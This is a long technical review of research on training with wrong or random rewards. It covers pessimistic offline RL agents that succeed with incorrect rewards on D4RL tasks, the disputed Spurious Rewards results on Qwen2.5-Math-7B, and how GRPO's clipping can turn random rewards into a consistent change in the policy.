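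Li and colleagues built a similar test in a grid world, where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm solved the task with each of the three wrong rewards, but imitation failed.

They also proved a general result. A pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

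$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0$$

where $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy π can expect under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost *c* is 1 for each action outside the data and 0 for each action inside it, so the constraint requires the policy never to leave the data. The resulting policy is nearly optimal for the true task under three main conditions:

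- The recordings cover the situations and actions that an optimal policy would produce.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- Among the policies that stay within the data, those that do best under the wrong reward are also nearly the best under the true one. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias.

If all the data come from one optimal policy, they have a positive bias for any reward, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Data from poor policies can also have this bias if the behaviour that lasts longest is also the most successful. This is often true when an attempt ends as soon as something goes wrong.

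Adding other behavior to the data can easily remove a positive data bias. Suppose the recordings also include a robot that marches on the spot for ten steps and earns no true reward. Walking and marching both stay within the data, so pessimism still keeps the robot from falling but no longer makes it walk. With zero rewards, the learner has no reason to prefer either. With negative rewards, it prefers marching, which earns 0 while walking earns −10.

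### Where wrong rewards failed

Halfcheetah fits this explanation. Its recordings all have the same length, so length can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. On the medium data, ATAC with wrong rewards scored about the same as imitation. On the medium-expert data, which mix mediocre and excellent behaviour, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but between 41 and 46 with wrong rewards, well below imitation. On the expert data the rewards hardly mattered, because nearly all the recorded behaviour was good.

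The medium-replay data contain many different ways to stay upright. For the hopper, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward but 48.1 with the negative one. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data, which researchers usually want, can make an offline learner worse when the rewards are poor. More diverse data contain more good behaviour but also more bad behaviour, which a learner with the wrong reward can choose.

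Some of the largest drops in score are poor evidence that the reward mattered. On the medium walker data, CQL scored 81.4 originally and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the researchers had removed the falls. Removing the falls also cut IQL's score on the expert hopper data from 110.3 to 24.3, with the rewards unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may become unstable when the data contain no end points. Halfcheetah has no falls to remove, so the failures on that task are much better evidence that the reward mattered.

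Decision Transformer has no built-in pessimism, yet its scores often hardly changed when the rewards were wrong. On the medium-expert halfcheetah data, it scored between 78 and 82 with every reward, including the true one. A more likely explanation than a survival instinct is that the algorithm mostly imitates the data and does not explicitly maximise reward.

### What the recordings already contained

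Overwriting the rewards did not remove all the information about the task. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the data because otherwise a learner could fall and still be in a situation the data covered. This was reasonable, but it required knowing that falls are bad. In Meta-World, they marked each success as an end point, which the learning algorithms treat as a state that lasts forever. They acknowledge that without these markers, successes and failures would all last 500 steps and there would generally be no positive bias.

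The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings. For most of the algorithms, they tried up to four pessimism settings for each combination of dataset and reward type, and kept the one with the best true score. This probably can't explain the large gap between ATAC and imitation on the medium hopper data, but someone without access to the true reward couldn't choose settings this way.

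The true reward also had an earlier influence, because the policies that generated D4RL's medium and expert recordings had learned from it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Offline training therefore did not need correct labels, but its data would have been different without an earlier learner that used them. The random recordings avoid this problem, and ATAC's best hopper score on them was 30.5.

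Choosing the training data can also be a way to control an agent. Li and colleagues deleted every step that carried a safety cost from 16 datasets in a safety benchmark, then ran ATAC on the remaining data without giving it the costs. It stayed within the benchmark's limit in 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. It exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six in all four tasks that involved driving in circles, so filtering the data did not guarantee safety in practice.

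The same mechanism can preserve unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues warn, for example, that new reward labels may not easily correct a social bias in the recordings, because a pessimistic learner still avoids behaviour outside the data.

### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

Researchers had already noticed that some offline tasks were insensitive to rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown checked whether the D4RL tasks needed a good reward at all before testing methods that learn a reward function from human comparisons between pieces of recorded behaviour. The check appears in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) and in the first version of that work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021).

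In one experiment, researchers replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On the medium halfcheetah data, the algorithm AWR earned 4,096 points with the true rewards, 3,984 with the average and 3,898 with zeros. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, in proportion to $\exp(A/\beta)$, where *A* is the advantage and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero, so AWR gives every action the same weight and simply imitates the data.

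Similar scores with true and wrong rewards can mean that the algorithm failed to learn, rather than that the task is easy without rewards. AWR learned little from the expert halfcheetah data under any reward, earning 468 points with true rewards and 493 with zeros, far less than it earned from the medium data. A constant reward can also be informative. In hopper, a positive reward at every step encourages the robot to stay upright, and AWR did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one.

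Rewards made a large difference in a maze where the recorded agent travelled to random places. AWR scored 104.4 points with the true reward and 55.0 with all rewards set to zero. The recordings contained routes to many destinations, so AWR needed the reward to learn which destination to choose.

These differences determine what a benchmark can measure. Shin and colleagues scored learned rewards on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and training with the true reward gets 100. On the medium halfcheetah data, their five ways of choosing human comparisons scored between 94 and 103, but setting every reward to zero would score about 95. In the maze, their best method scored 93.5, while zero rewards would score about 10. Only the maze result is good evidence that the method learned a useful reward.

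Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. To estimate a dataset's positive bias, they subtract the lowest score obtained with zero, random or negative rewards from the best achievable score, then divide the best achievable score by the result. With 100 as the best score, the bias calculated from ATAC's results is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for the medium hopper data and 100/(100 − 41), or about 1.7, for the medium-expert halfcheetah data. The higher the bias, the weaker the evidence a good score provides that the algorithm used the reward.

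Later work has partly adopted this advice. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected new datasets for testing learned rewards, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cited the survival instinct when explaining why it used those datasets. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores with true rewards and with zero rewards for every offline task. On most of these tasks, the results from learned rewards fall between the two scores, so readers can see how much a learned reward adds.

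Other studies still report results on the original locomotion data. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) labels recordings by how closely they resemble one expert example, and reports better overall results on D4RL locomotion than IQL achieves with true rewards. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the labels are good, because IQL can do as well with wrong rewards as with true ones. In Li's experiments on the medium hopper data, IQL scored 57.4 with true rewards, 59.0 with random ones and 63.0 with negative ones. To show that new labels help, researchers have to get better results with them than with wrong rewards, using the same data and algorithm.

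The 2023 result also depends on how hard the task is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained simulated cars to brake for pedestrians who might be hidden from view. UDS, a simple labelling method that gives unlabelled steps a constant minimum reward, was good enough in easy scenes. In more complex scenes, labels that reflected human judgements of safety produced more reliable braking, although the benefit varied between algorithms.

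## A language model that improved with random rewards

In 2025, researchers scored a language model's answers to maths problems with the equivalent of a coin toss and trained it on those scores. Its result on a standard test rose from 49% to about 71%, compared with about 78% after training on correct scores. The model learned only from its own answers, whereas the agents in the offline experiments had recordings of good behaviour to stay close to. The improvement therefore had to come from the model, the prompts or the training algorithm. Critics soon argued that the starting score was too low and that the model had already seen the test questions.

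### Five ways to score an answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mostly competition questions. The researchers used GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each of 64 problems at every step, and left out its usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

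The researchers scored each answer 1 or 0 under one of five rules, then tested the model on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. The table's last column shows the gain in percentage points over the starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | An answer scores 1 if | Score after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | it is correct | 78.2% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's most common answer before training | 76.4% | 27.1 |
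| Incorrect label | it matches that most common answer, using only problems where the answer is wrong | 73.6% | 24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin comes up heads | 65.0% | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 71.4% | 13.8 |

The ranking of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops. Between steps 150 and 300, the model trained with format rewards fell from 71.4% to about 63%, while the model trained with random rewards kept improving.

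Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026. The new abstract repeats the gains of 29.1 points for ground truth and 21.4 for random rewards but omits the other three. It adds a warning that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The incorrect-label reward goes to one particular wrong answer and treats all other answers the same, right or wrong. The gain from it is therefore less surprising than a gain from reversing the correct reward would be. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the true value, so an answer that matches one may contain mostly good reasoning. An answer also has to be complete and readable to match any label, so the rule partly rewards format. The random reward is a more informative test because it favors neither good reasoning nor format.

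### When every reward is zero

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with different probabilities of giving a reward. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, the MATH-500 score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. The score did not change when the probability was zero.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO's formula gives each one an advantage of zero. The model can therefore learn from rewards only if they differ within a group, but it improved even when those differences were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

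An average of about one random reward per step was enough to start the improvement. At the lowest non-zero reward probability, 0.001, only about one of the 1,024 answers produced in a step is rewarded. That answer has an advantage of about +3.9, and the other 15 in its group have about −0.26 each. Nearly all the other groups contribute nothing.

These runs differ only in their rewards, so they are good evidence that the rewards caused the updates. In this setting, the improvement required rewards that varied, but those rewards did not have to carry information about correctness. The effects of random rewards should cancel on average, and the result does not explain why the updates instead moved the model in a helpful direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the direction to clipping, and they found no reliable improvement when they removed its effect.

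### Other models and newer problems

Models outside the Qwen family mostly stayed where they were or got worse when trained with the same spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, including versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0% on MATH-500, made significant gains only with the ground-truth reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved when the reward carried information about the answer.

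General-purpose Qwen2.5 models benefited from incorrect labels and format rewards, but the smaller models gained less from random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the main model, took more than 100 steps to start improving with random rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from their earlier training that spurious rewards can bring out.

This matters for other research because many studies had tested new training methods only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on a wider range of models. One trained on a single example, and the other used the model's own majority answers to the test questions. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve the others. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 ICML conference recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine control, much as Li and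 colleagues had recommended for offline algorithms.

The gains also shrank on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 15.3 points with ground-truth rewards and by about 10 points with format, incorrect or random rewards. On the 2025 competition, which took place after every model in the study had been released, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues caution that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing, even though they averaged eight attempts. They argue that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen originally learned in training, so spurious rewards had less to draw out. But the model could also have produced these results by memorising some of the older questions.

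### Code that never runs

To explain why Qwen was different, Shao and colleagues looked at how it solved problems before training. In 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program, although it could not run it. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote code to calculate it, made up the program's output (about 10.8167, given to many decimal places), and then gave the correct answer of 3√13. The researchers call this code reasoning.

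Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0% of the time. (A table in the paper's first version gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. With random rewards, the share rose gradually and eventually reached 95.6%.

After 150 steps of training with random rewards, the model answered a net 78 more questions correctly. The paper's breakdown implies that about 64 of these came from questions where it had switched from ordinary language to code. But its answers must also have improved in some other way. If answers with code had stayed 60.9% accurate and other answers 28.0%, using code 95.6% of the time would have raised the score to only 59.5%, whereas the trained model reached about 71%.

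With ground-truth rewards, by contrast, the model's use of code rose sharply at first but then declined, and by step 150 it used code for only 237 of the 500 questions. By then it had become much better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from random ones, even though the two gains look similar in size.

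More code and better scores could both result from some other change, so Shao and colleagues also manipulated the use of code directly. They made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen-Math models but had little effect on the others.

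Even within the Qwen family, answers that use code are not always more accurate. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, and these were correct 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for answers without code. When this model improved, the gain came almost entirely from using code less. A training method that strengthens a model's existing tendencies will therefore help only if those tendencies lead to correct answers.

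The researchers then tried to remove the benefit by rewarding answers only if they met the original condition and contained no Python. Format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Incorrect labels worked as well as before on MATH-500 but gave smaller gains on harder tests, and ground-truth rewards still worked. So code reasoning explains much of the gain from format rewards and less of the gain from incorrect labels. Avoiding repetition may be another useful habit. Qwen-Math models tended to repeat themselves, and a reward that only penalised answers with a string repeated more than ten times also improved them. The evidence supports Shao and colleagues' modest claim that code reasoning is one example of a habit that training can strengthen.

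### A disputed starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that the gains in *Spurious Rewards* and most of six other popular papers were unclear because the papers had underestimated how good the models were before training. They compared the papers' starting scores with those from the models' developers and from a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in that evaluation, about 15 points more than the 49.4% reported in *Spurious Rewards*. In several of the seven papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation.

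The difference is large enough to change how the result is interpreted. With a starting score of 64.3%, the random-reward model's final score of 70.8% would be a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the ground-truth gain would fall from 29.1 points to 14.2. Random rewards would then have produced less than half the gain of correct ones, rather than almost three quarters.

This calculation assumes that a better evaluation would have raised only the untrained model's score. If it had also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would be unchanged. Chandak and colleagues could not settle this by comparing published scores, and they asked researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind their results.

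The Spurious Rewards team responded with experiments on the wording of the prompt. They agreed that different prompts lead papers to report different starting scores, and found that the untrained model was extremely sensitive to them:

| Prompt for the untrained model | MATH-500 score | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
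| The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The Latin placeholder text has nothing to do with mathematics, but it raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Not all irrelevant text had this effect, and the researchers don't claim to know why this passage did.

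Better formatting explains some of the differences between prompts but not all of them. With the default prompt, 78.9% of answers were readable and 49.4% were correct, so about 63% of the readable answers were correct. At that rate, making every answer readable might add about 13 points. But the "Math Problem" label produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt, using ground-truth, format and random rewards. They report that three of the prompts, including the default and the one from SimpleRL-Zoo, led to similar final scores, which supports their claim that the finding does not depend on one prompt. The result also supports the critics, because a run that starts with a higher score and ends at a similar one gains less. A random-reward run that started at 63.2% and ended near 71% would have gained about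 8 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found an even higher starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they removed the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The model had not trained on conversations in this format, so the template may have hindered it. Without the template, and always choosing its most probable next token, the model scored 72.2%, slightly more than Shao's model did after training with random rewards. The difference of about one point is not important because the two studies used different test settings, but much of the apparent gain from random rewards could be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

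The trained model behaved differently under the default prompt, and the zero-reward run shows that this change depended on the rewards. The dispute is about what the model learned. It could have learned from random rewards to use an existing ability more reliably without getting better at mathematics.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Companies train language models on text from the internet, where MATH-500 problems appear alongside their solutions. If a model has memorised these, further training might make it recall them more often without improving its reasoning.

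To check, the researchers gave each model only the beginning of a problem. One MATH-500 question starts "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it with the original ending, "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?", and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

The table shows the results when models saw the first 60% of each problem. A completion counted only if it reproduced the remaining text exactly.

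| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could complete many problems from older tests but none from the two tests that appeared after its release. This is very hard to explain unless its training data contained the older problems. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each one, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

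Qwen's answers are weaker evidence of memorization than its completions, because once it had reconstructed a question, it could have solved it normally. But if it had answered only the questions it reconstructed exactly (54.6%), with its best overall accuracy of 72.2%, it would have got about 39% of all the problems right. Its actual score was higher, which suggests that it also remembered solutions, or that the problems it remembered were easier than average. Some inexact completions may also have preserved the meaning of the question.

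Contamination of the test doesn't establish that memory caused the gain from random rewards. Shao's model trained on DeepScaleR, not on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues believe the DeepScaleR problems are uncontaminated because none of its component datasets appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. But DeepScaleR includes AMC and AIME problems, and Qwen could complete many problems from both competitions in Wu's test, so a list of sources may not be enough to rule out contamination. Even with uncontaminated training problems, memory could raise the test score if training made the model more likely to write in the way that leads it to a remembered solution.

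Code reasoning and memorization may both contribute to the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that some of Qwen's answers to incomplete questions contained sound reasoning and valid Python code, and they suggest that the model had seen benchmark problems together with detailed solutions. Strengthening the use of code could therefore also strengthen recall of those solutions. Shao and colleagues found some evidence against simple recall of answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, though it stopped using code when they reworded the problems with a different story.

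### New arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if Qwen's gains came from general mathematical ability, random rewards should also work on problems it could not have memorised. They wrote a program that generated 1,000 random arithmetic problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained models separately on the 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing.

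Many answers were long decimals, so a reward only for exact answers would almost never have paid. For the correct reward, Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the right answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 50 earns 0.25.

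With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Two runs with random rewards were unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding a common wrong answer did little better. An inverted reward, which gives higher scores to worse answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also made stable gains only with the correct reward, though it never beat the best of 16 attempts it made before training.

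Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out general ability as the explanation and that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The experiment shows that random rewards do not improve Qwen at every kind of mathematics, but it does not establish why, because it changed the type of problem as well as removing contamination. Long arithmetic without a calculator mostly tests careful calculation, and a model that writes code but cannot run it still has to do every step itself. Random rewards could have failed because Qwen had no better habit for them to strengthen. The experiment also included only two runs with random rewards, which is few given how much such runs vary.

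A closer test would keep Shao's training unchanged and evaluate the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500. The closest existing evidence is the evaluation on AIME 2025, whose problems are much harder. The gains there were small, which favours Wu's explanation.

In the later version of the study, Wu and colleagues compared the models' answers before and after training. The wording and the token probabilities both changed less on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic problems. They interpret this as a sign that training made the models retrieve solutions they had already learned. The measurements also fit a model that solves familiar problems in much the same way as before but makes fewer formatting mistakes.

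### Looking for memory inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised solutions inside the network by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the tokens in a text lower probabilities. When Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen was learning a shortcut from particular questions to remembered answers, at the expense of its general grasp of language.

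The researchers used path patching to locate the shortcut. This method copies internal activity from one network into another and measures how the output changes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so they copied activity from the trained model into the original one layer at a time and checked how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying from the feed-forward parts of the layers, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge, restored more accuracy than copying from the attention parts. The effect remained large through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama had no comparable pattern.

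Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a remembered answer, and that later layers adapt to it. They also report raising and lowering the model's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain feed-forward neurons. Because they changed the neurons directly, this result is better evidence than the perplexity figures that these neurons affect the answers.

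It is less clear that the neurons retrieve memories. Yan and colleagues classed a question as "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This group must also include questions the model got right because it had switched to code, formatted its answer correctly, or been luckier on the second attempt. In Shao's data, most of the improvement came from questions on which the model had switched to code. A circuit that distinguishes Yan's two groups could therefore be a circuit for any of these changes. The circuit's location is also uncertain, because copying from much earlier layers restored accuracy about as well as copying from layers 18 to 20.

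In Yan and colleagues' control test, spurious rewards still produced a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, which Qwen could not have memorised. This suggests that memorisation was not the only source of improvement. Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions in a more standard way and to use abilities it already had. This is close to Shao's original explanation, although the effect was much smaller than on MATH-500.

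*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination probably explains some of the 21.4 points, and the unsuitable default prompt probably explains a good deal more. Neither is likely to explain every case, since Chen and colleagues argue that spurious rewards can also help without contamination, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports gains from random rewards in OLMo and Llama models as well as Qwen.

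## How a training algorithm can turn random rewards into a consistent change

Under Williams's rule, random rewards don't push a policy in any particular direction, because the expected policy gradient is zero. Yet over 300 steps of training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more and more code and its MATH-500 score kept rising. Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If most of the model's answers are correct, most of the rewarded answers will be correct, but so will most of the penalised ones, so the model's tendency to answer correctly doesn't explain the improvement.

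They instead suspect clipping, which GRPO has and Williams's rule lacks. Other researchers have tested this idea, with conflicting results. Oertell and colleagues found that performance stayed flat under random rewards when the algorithm had no clipping, while Chen and colleagues found that GRPO often improved the model with clipping switched off.

### The clipped objective

Generating answers is slow, so GRPO uses each batch for several updates. In Shao's setup, a batch contained 1,024 answers, which the algorithm split into eight mini-batches of 128, with one update for each. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO measures the difference with a ratio for each token,

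$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the probability of the token when the model wrote the answer and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is its probability now. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

where $\hat A$ is the answer's advantage. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

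If the advantage is positive, the update raises the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability until the ratio reaches 0.8. Each limit applies to only one sign of the advantage, so a token with a ratio of 1.3 and a negative advantage still contributes its full gradient.

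Random rewards normally cancel because a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one. Clipping breaks the balance. Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's ratio above 1.2, and the coin now gives its answer an advantage of +1 or −1. The +1 has no effect and the −1 pushes the token down, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8 the opposite happens. Shao and colleagues derive the average push on a token under random rewards:

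$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho_t & \text{if }\rho_t<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho_t\le1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla\rho_t & \text{if }\rho_t>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Here $\nabla\rho_t$ is the direction the weights would have to move to raise the ratio, and μ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, about 0.48 for fair coin-flip rewards and groups of 16. The paper calls this push the clipping bias. It moves the probability of a token that has crossed a limit back towards its value at the start of the batch.

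### Why likely tokens gain

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping's pull towards the starting point favours likely tokens, because the limits are proportional to the starting probability. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token down on average, though it will push it up if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping starts to push it down after a rise of only 0.004.

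The example is incomplete because the rare token's probability also has a lower limit, 0.016, below which clipping pushes it back up. Whether the probability falls overall depends on how often it crosses each limit and how strongly clipping pushes it back.

In the two-action policy from the start of this report, the balance tips towards the more likely option. Action A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.3, so B's limits are 0.24 and 0.36. B reaches its upper limit when θ, the log-odds of A, falls by 0.27, and its lower limit when θ rises by 0.31. A coin's first update is as likely to lower θ as to raise it by the same amount, so B crosses its upper limit slightly more often. The pull back is also stronger at the upper limit, by about 0.23 to 0.18, because probabilities respond more to θ when they are closer to 0.5. A's limits are further away and tip the balance in the same direction, so the policy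 drifts towards A on average. If both actions had started at 0.5, the effects would have cancelled. The coin still causes the policy to move, but the consistent part of that movement comes from the clipping rule and the policy's initial preferences.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more likely to write code than not, and its answers with code were more often correct, so strengthening this habit would raise its score. Shao and colleagues expect training to favour likely behaviour in every model, but to help only where that behaviour is also good. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for instance, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of the rest.

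### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways: deleting the clip function from the program, enlarging the mini-batch to the size of the whole batch, and shrinking the batch to the size of a mini-batch. With either of the last two changes, the model makes only one update per batch, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

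When the researchers trained the model with clipping, random rewards raised its score, its use of code, and the average probability of the tokens it wrote. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant, and they found no robust improvement in runs of up to 650 steps.

The runs with one update per batch stayed within a steady range, but they made only an eighth as many updates as the standard run, so their 650 steps contained about as many updates as 81 standard steps. When the mini-batch was as large as the whole batch, each update also averaged over eight times as many answers, which cancels more of the randomness. These runs therefore had less opportunity to move in any direction, so their flat results are weaker evidence about clipping than they seem.

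Deleting the clip function is a better test because it keeps the number of updates the same. Across several seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers), runs without clipping were extremely erratic, but some reached high scores. Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain without clipping, which at most makes the gain more reliable.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but in the February 2026 abstract they present clipping bias as the explanation for the improvement.

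### Four algorithms and a two-armed bandit

Oertell and colleagues used random rewards to check whether four algorithms follow the true policy gradient. They used each algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset.

RLOO is Williams's rule with a "leave-one-out" baseline. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

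Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and each answer's baseline is the mean score of the other three. Subtracting the baseline gives each rewarded answer 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each unrewarded one 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Because an answer's baseline doesn't depend on that answer, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

For each pair of answers, REBEL adjusts the model so that the change in the first answer's log-probability, minus the change in the second's, matches the difference between their rewards times a step size. If a coin flip gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, REBEL makes the first more likely relative to the second, but the flip was equally likely to produce the opposite change.

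The other two algorithms use clipping. They are GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO took the clipped objective.

Training with RLOO and REBEL improved the model's performance only when the rewards were correct. With random rewards, performance stayed flat. Training on random rewards with PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

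Oertell and colleagues attribute the consistent change to "heuristics like clipping or normalization", where normalisation means dividing by the group's standard deviation. Under random rewards, only clipping can push the model in a consistent direction, because the advantages average zero with or without the division. Normalisation can still change the size of the random steps.

On a two-armed bandit whose arms were equally good on average, REINFORCE showed no preference, while GRPO drifted towards whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start. This is the best evidence that the clipping bias exists, because a bandit has no prompt format, memorised solutions or code that could explain the drift. But it gives little indication of how large the bias is in a language model. The seed that made Qwen worse suggests that random movement could outweigh any helpful bias, at least in these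 runs.

### Is the bias too small to matter?

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping affects too few tokens to explain the improvement. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They split the objective into a raw part, which is the objective without clipping, and a correction that clipping at the upper limit adds. They then proved a bound on the correction's average size that depends on how often tokens cross the limit, how long the answers are, and how far one update can change a token's probability. With values from their training runs, including a learning rate of 0.0000005, groups of 16 and answers of 4,096 tokens, the raw part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

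That conclusion doesn't follow from the bound alone, because the bound compares sizes and ignores signs. Under random rewards, the raw part is large on each update but averages zero. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a constant push grows in proportion to that number. A constant push one seventeenth as large would match the random total after about 17², or 289, updates, and Shao's 300 training steps contained 2,400 updates. The real corrections don't all point the same way, and the ratio of 17 is only a minimum, so this calculation doesn't show that the bias outgrows the random part, only that a small average size isn't enough to rule the bias out.

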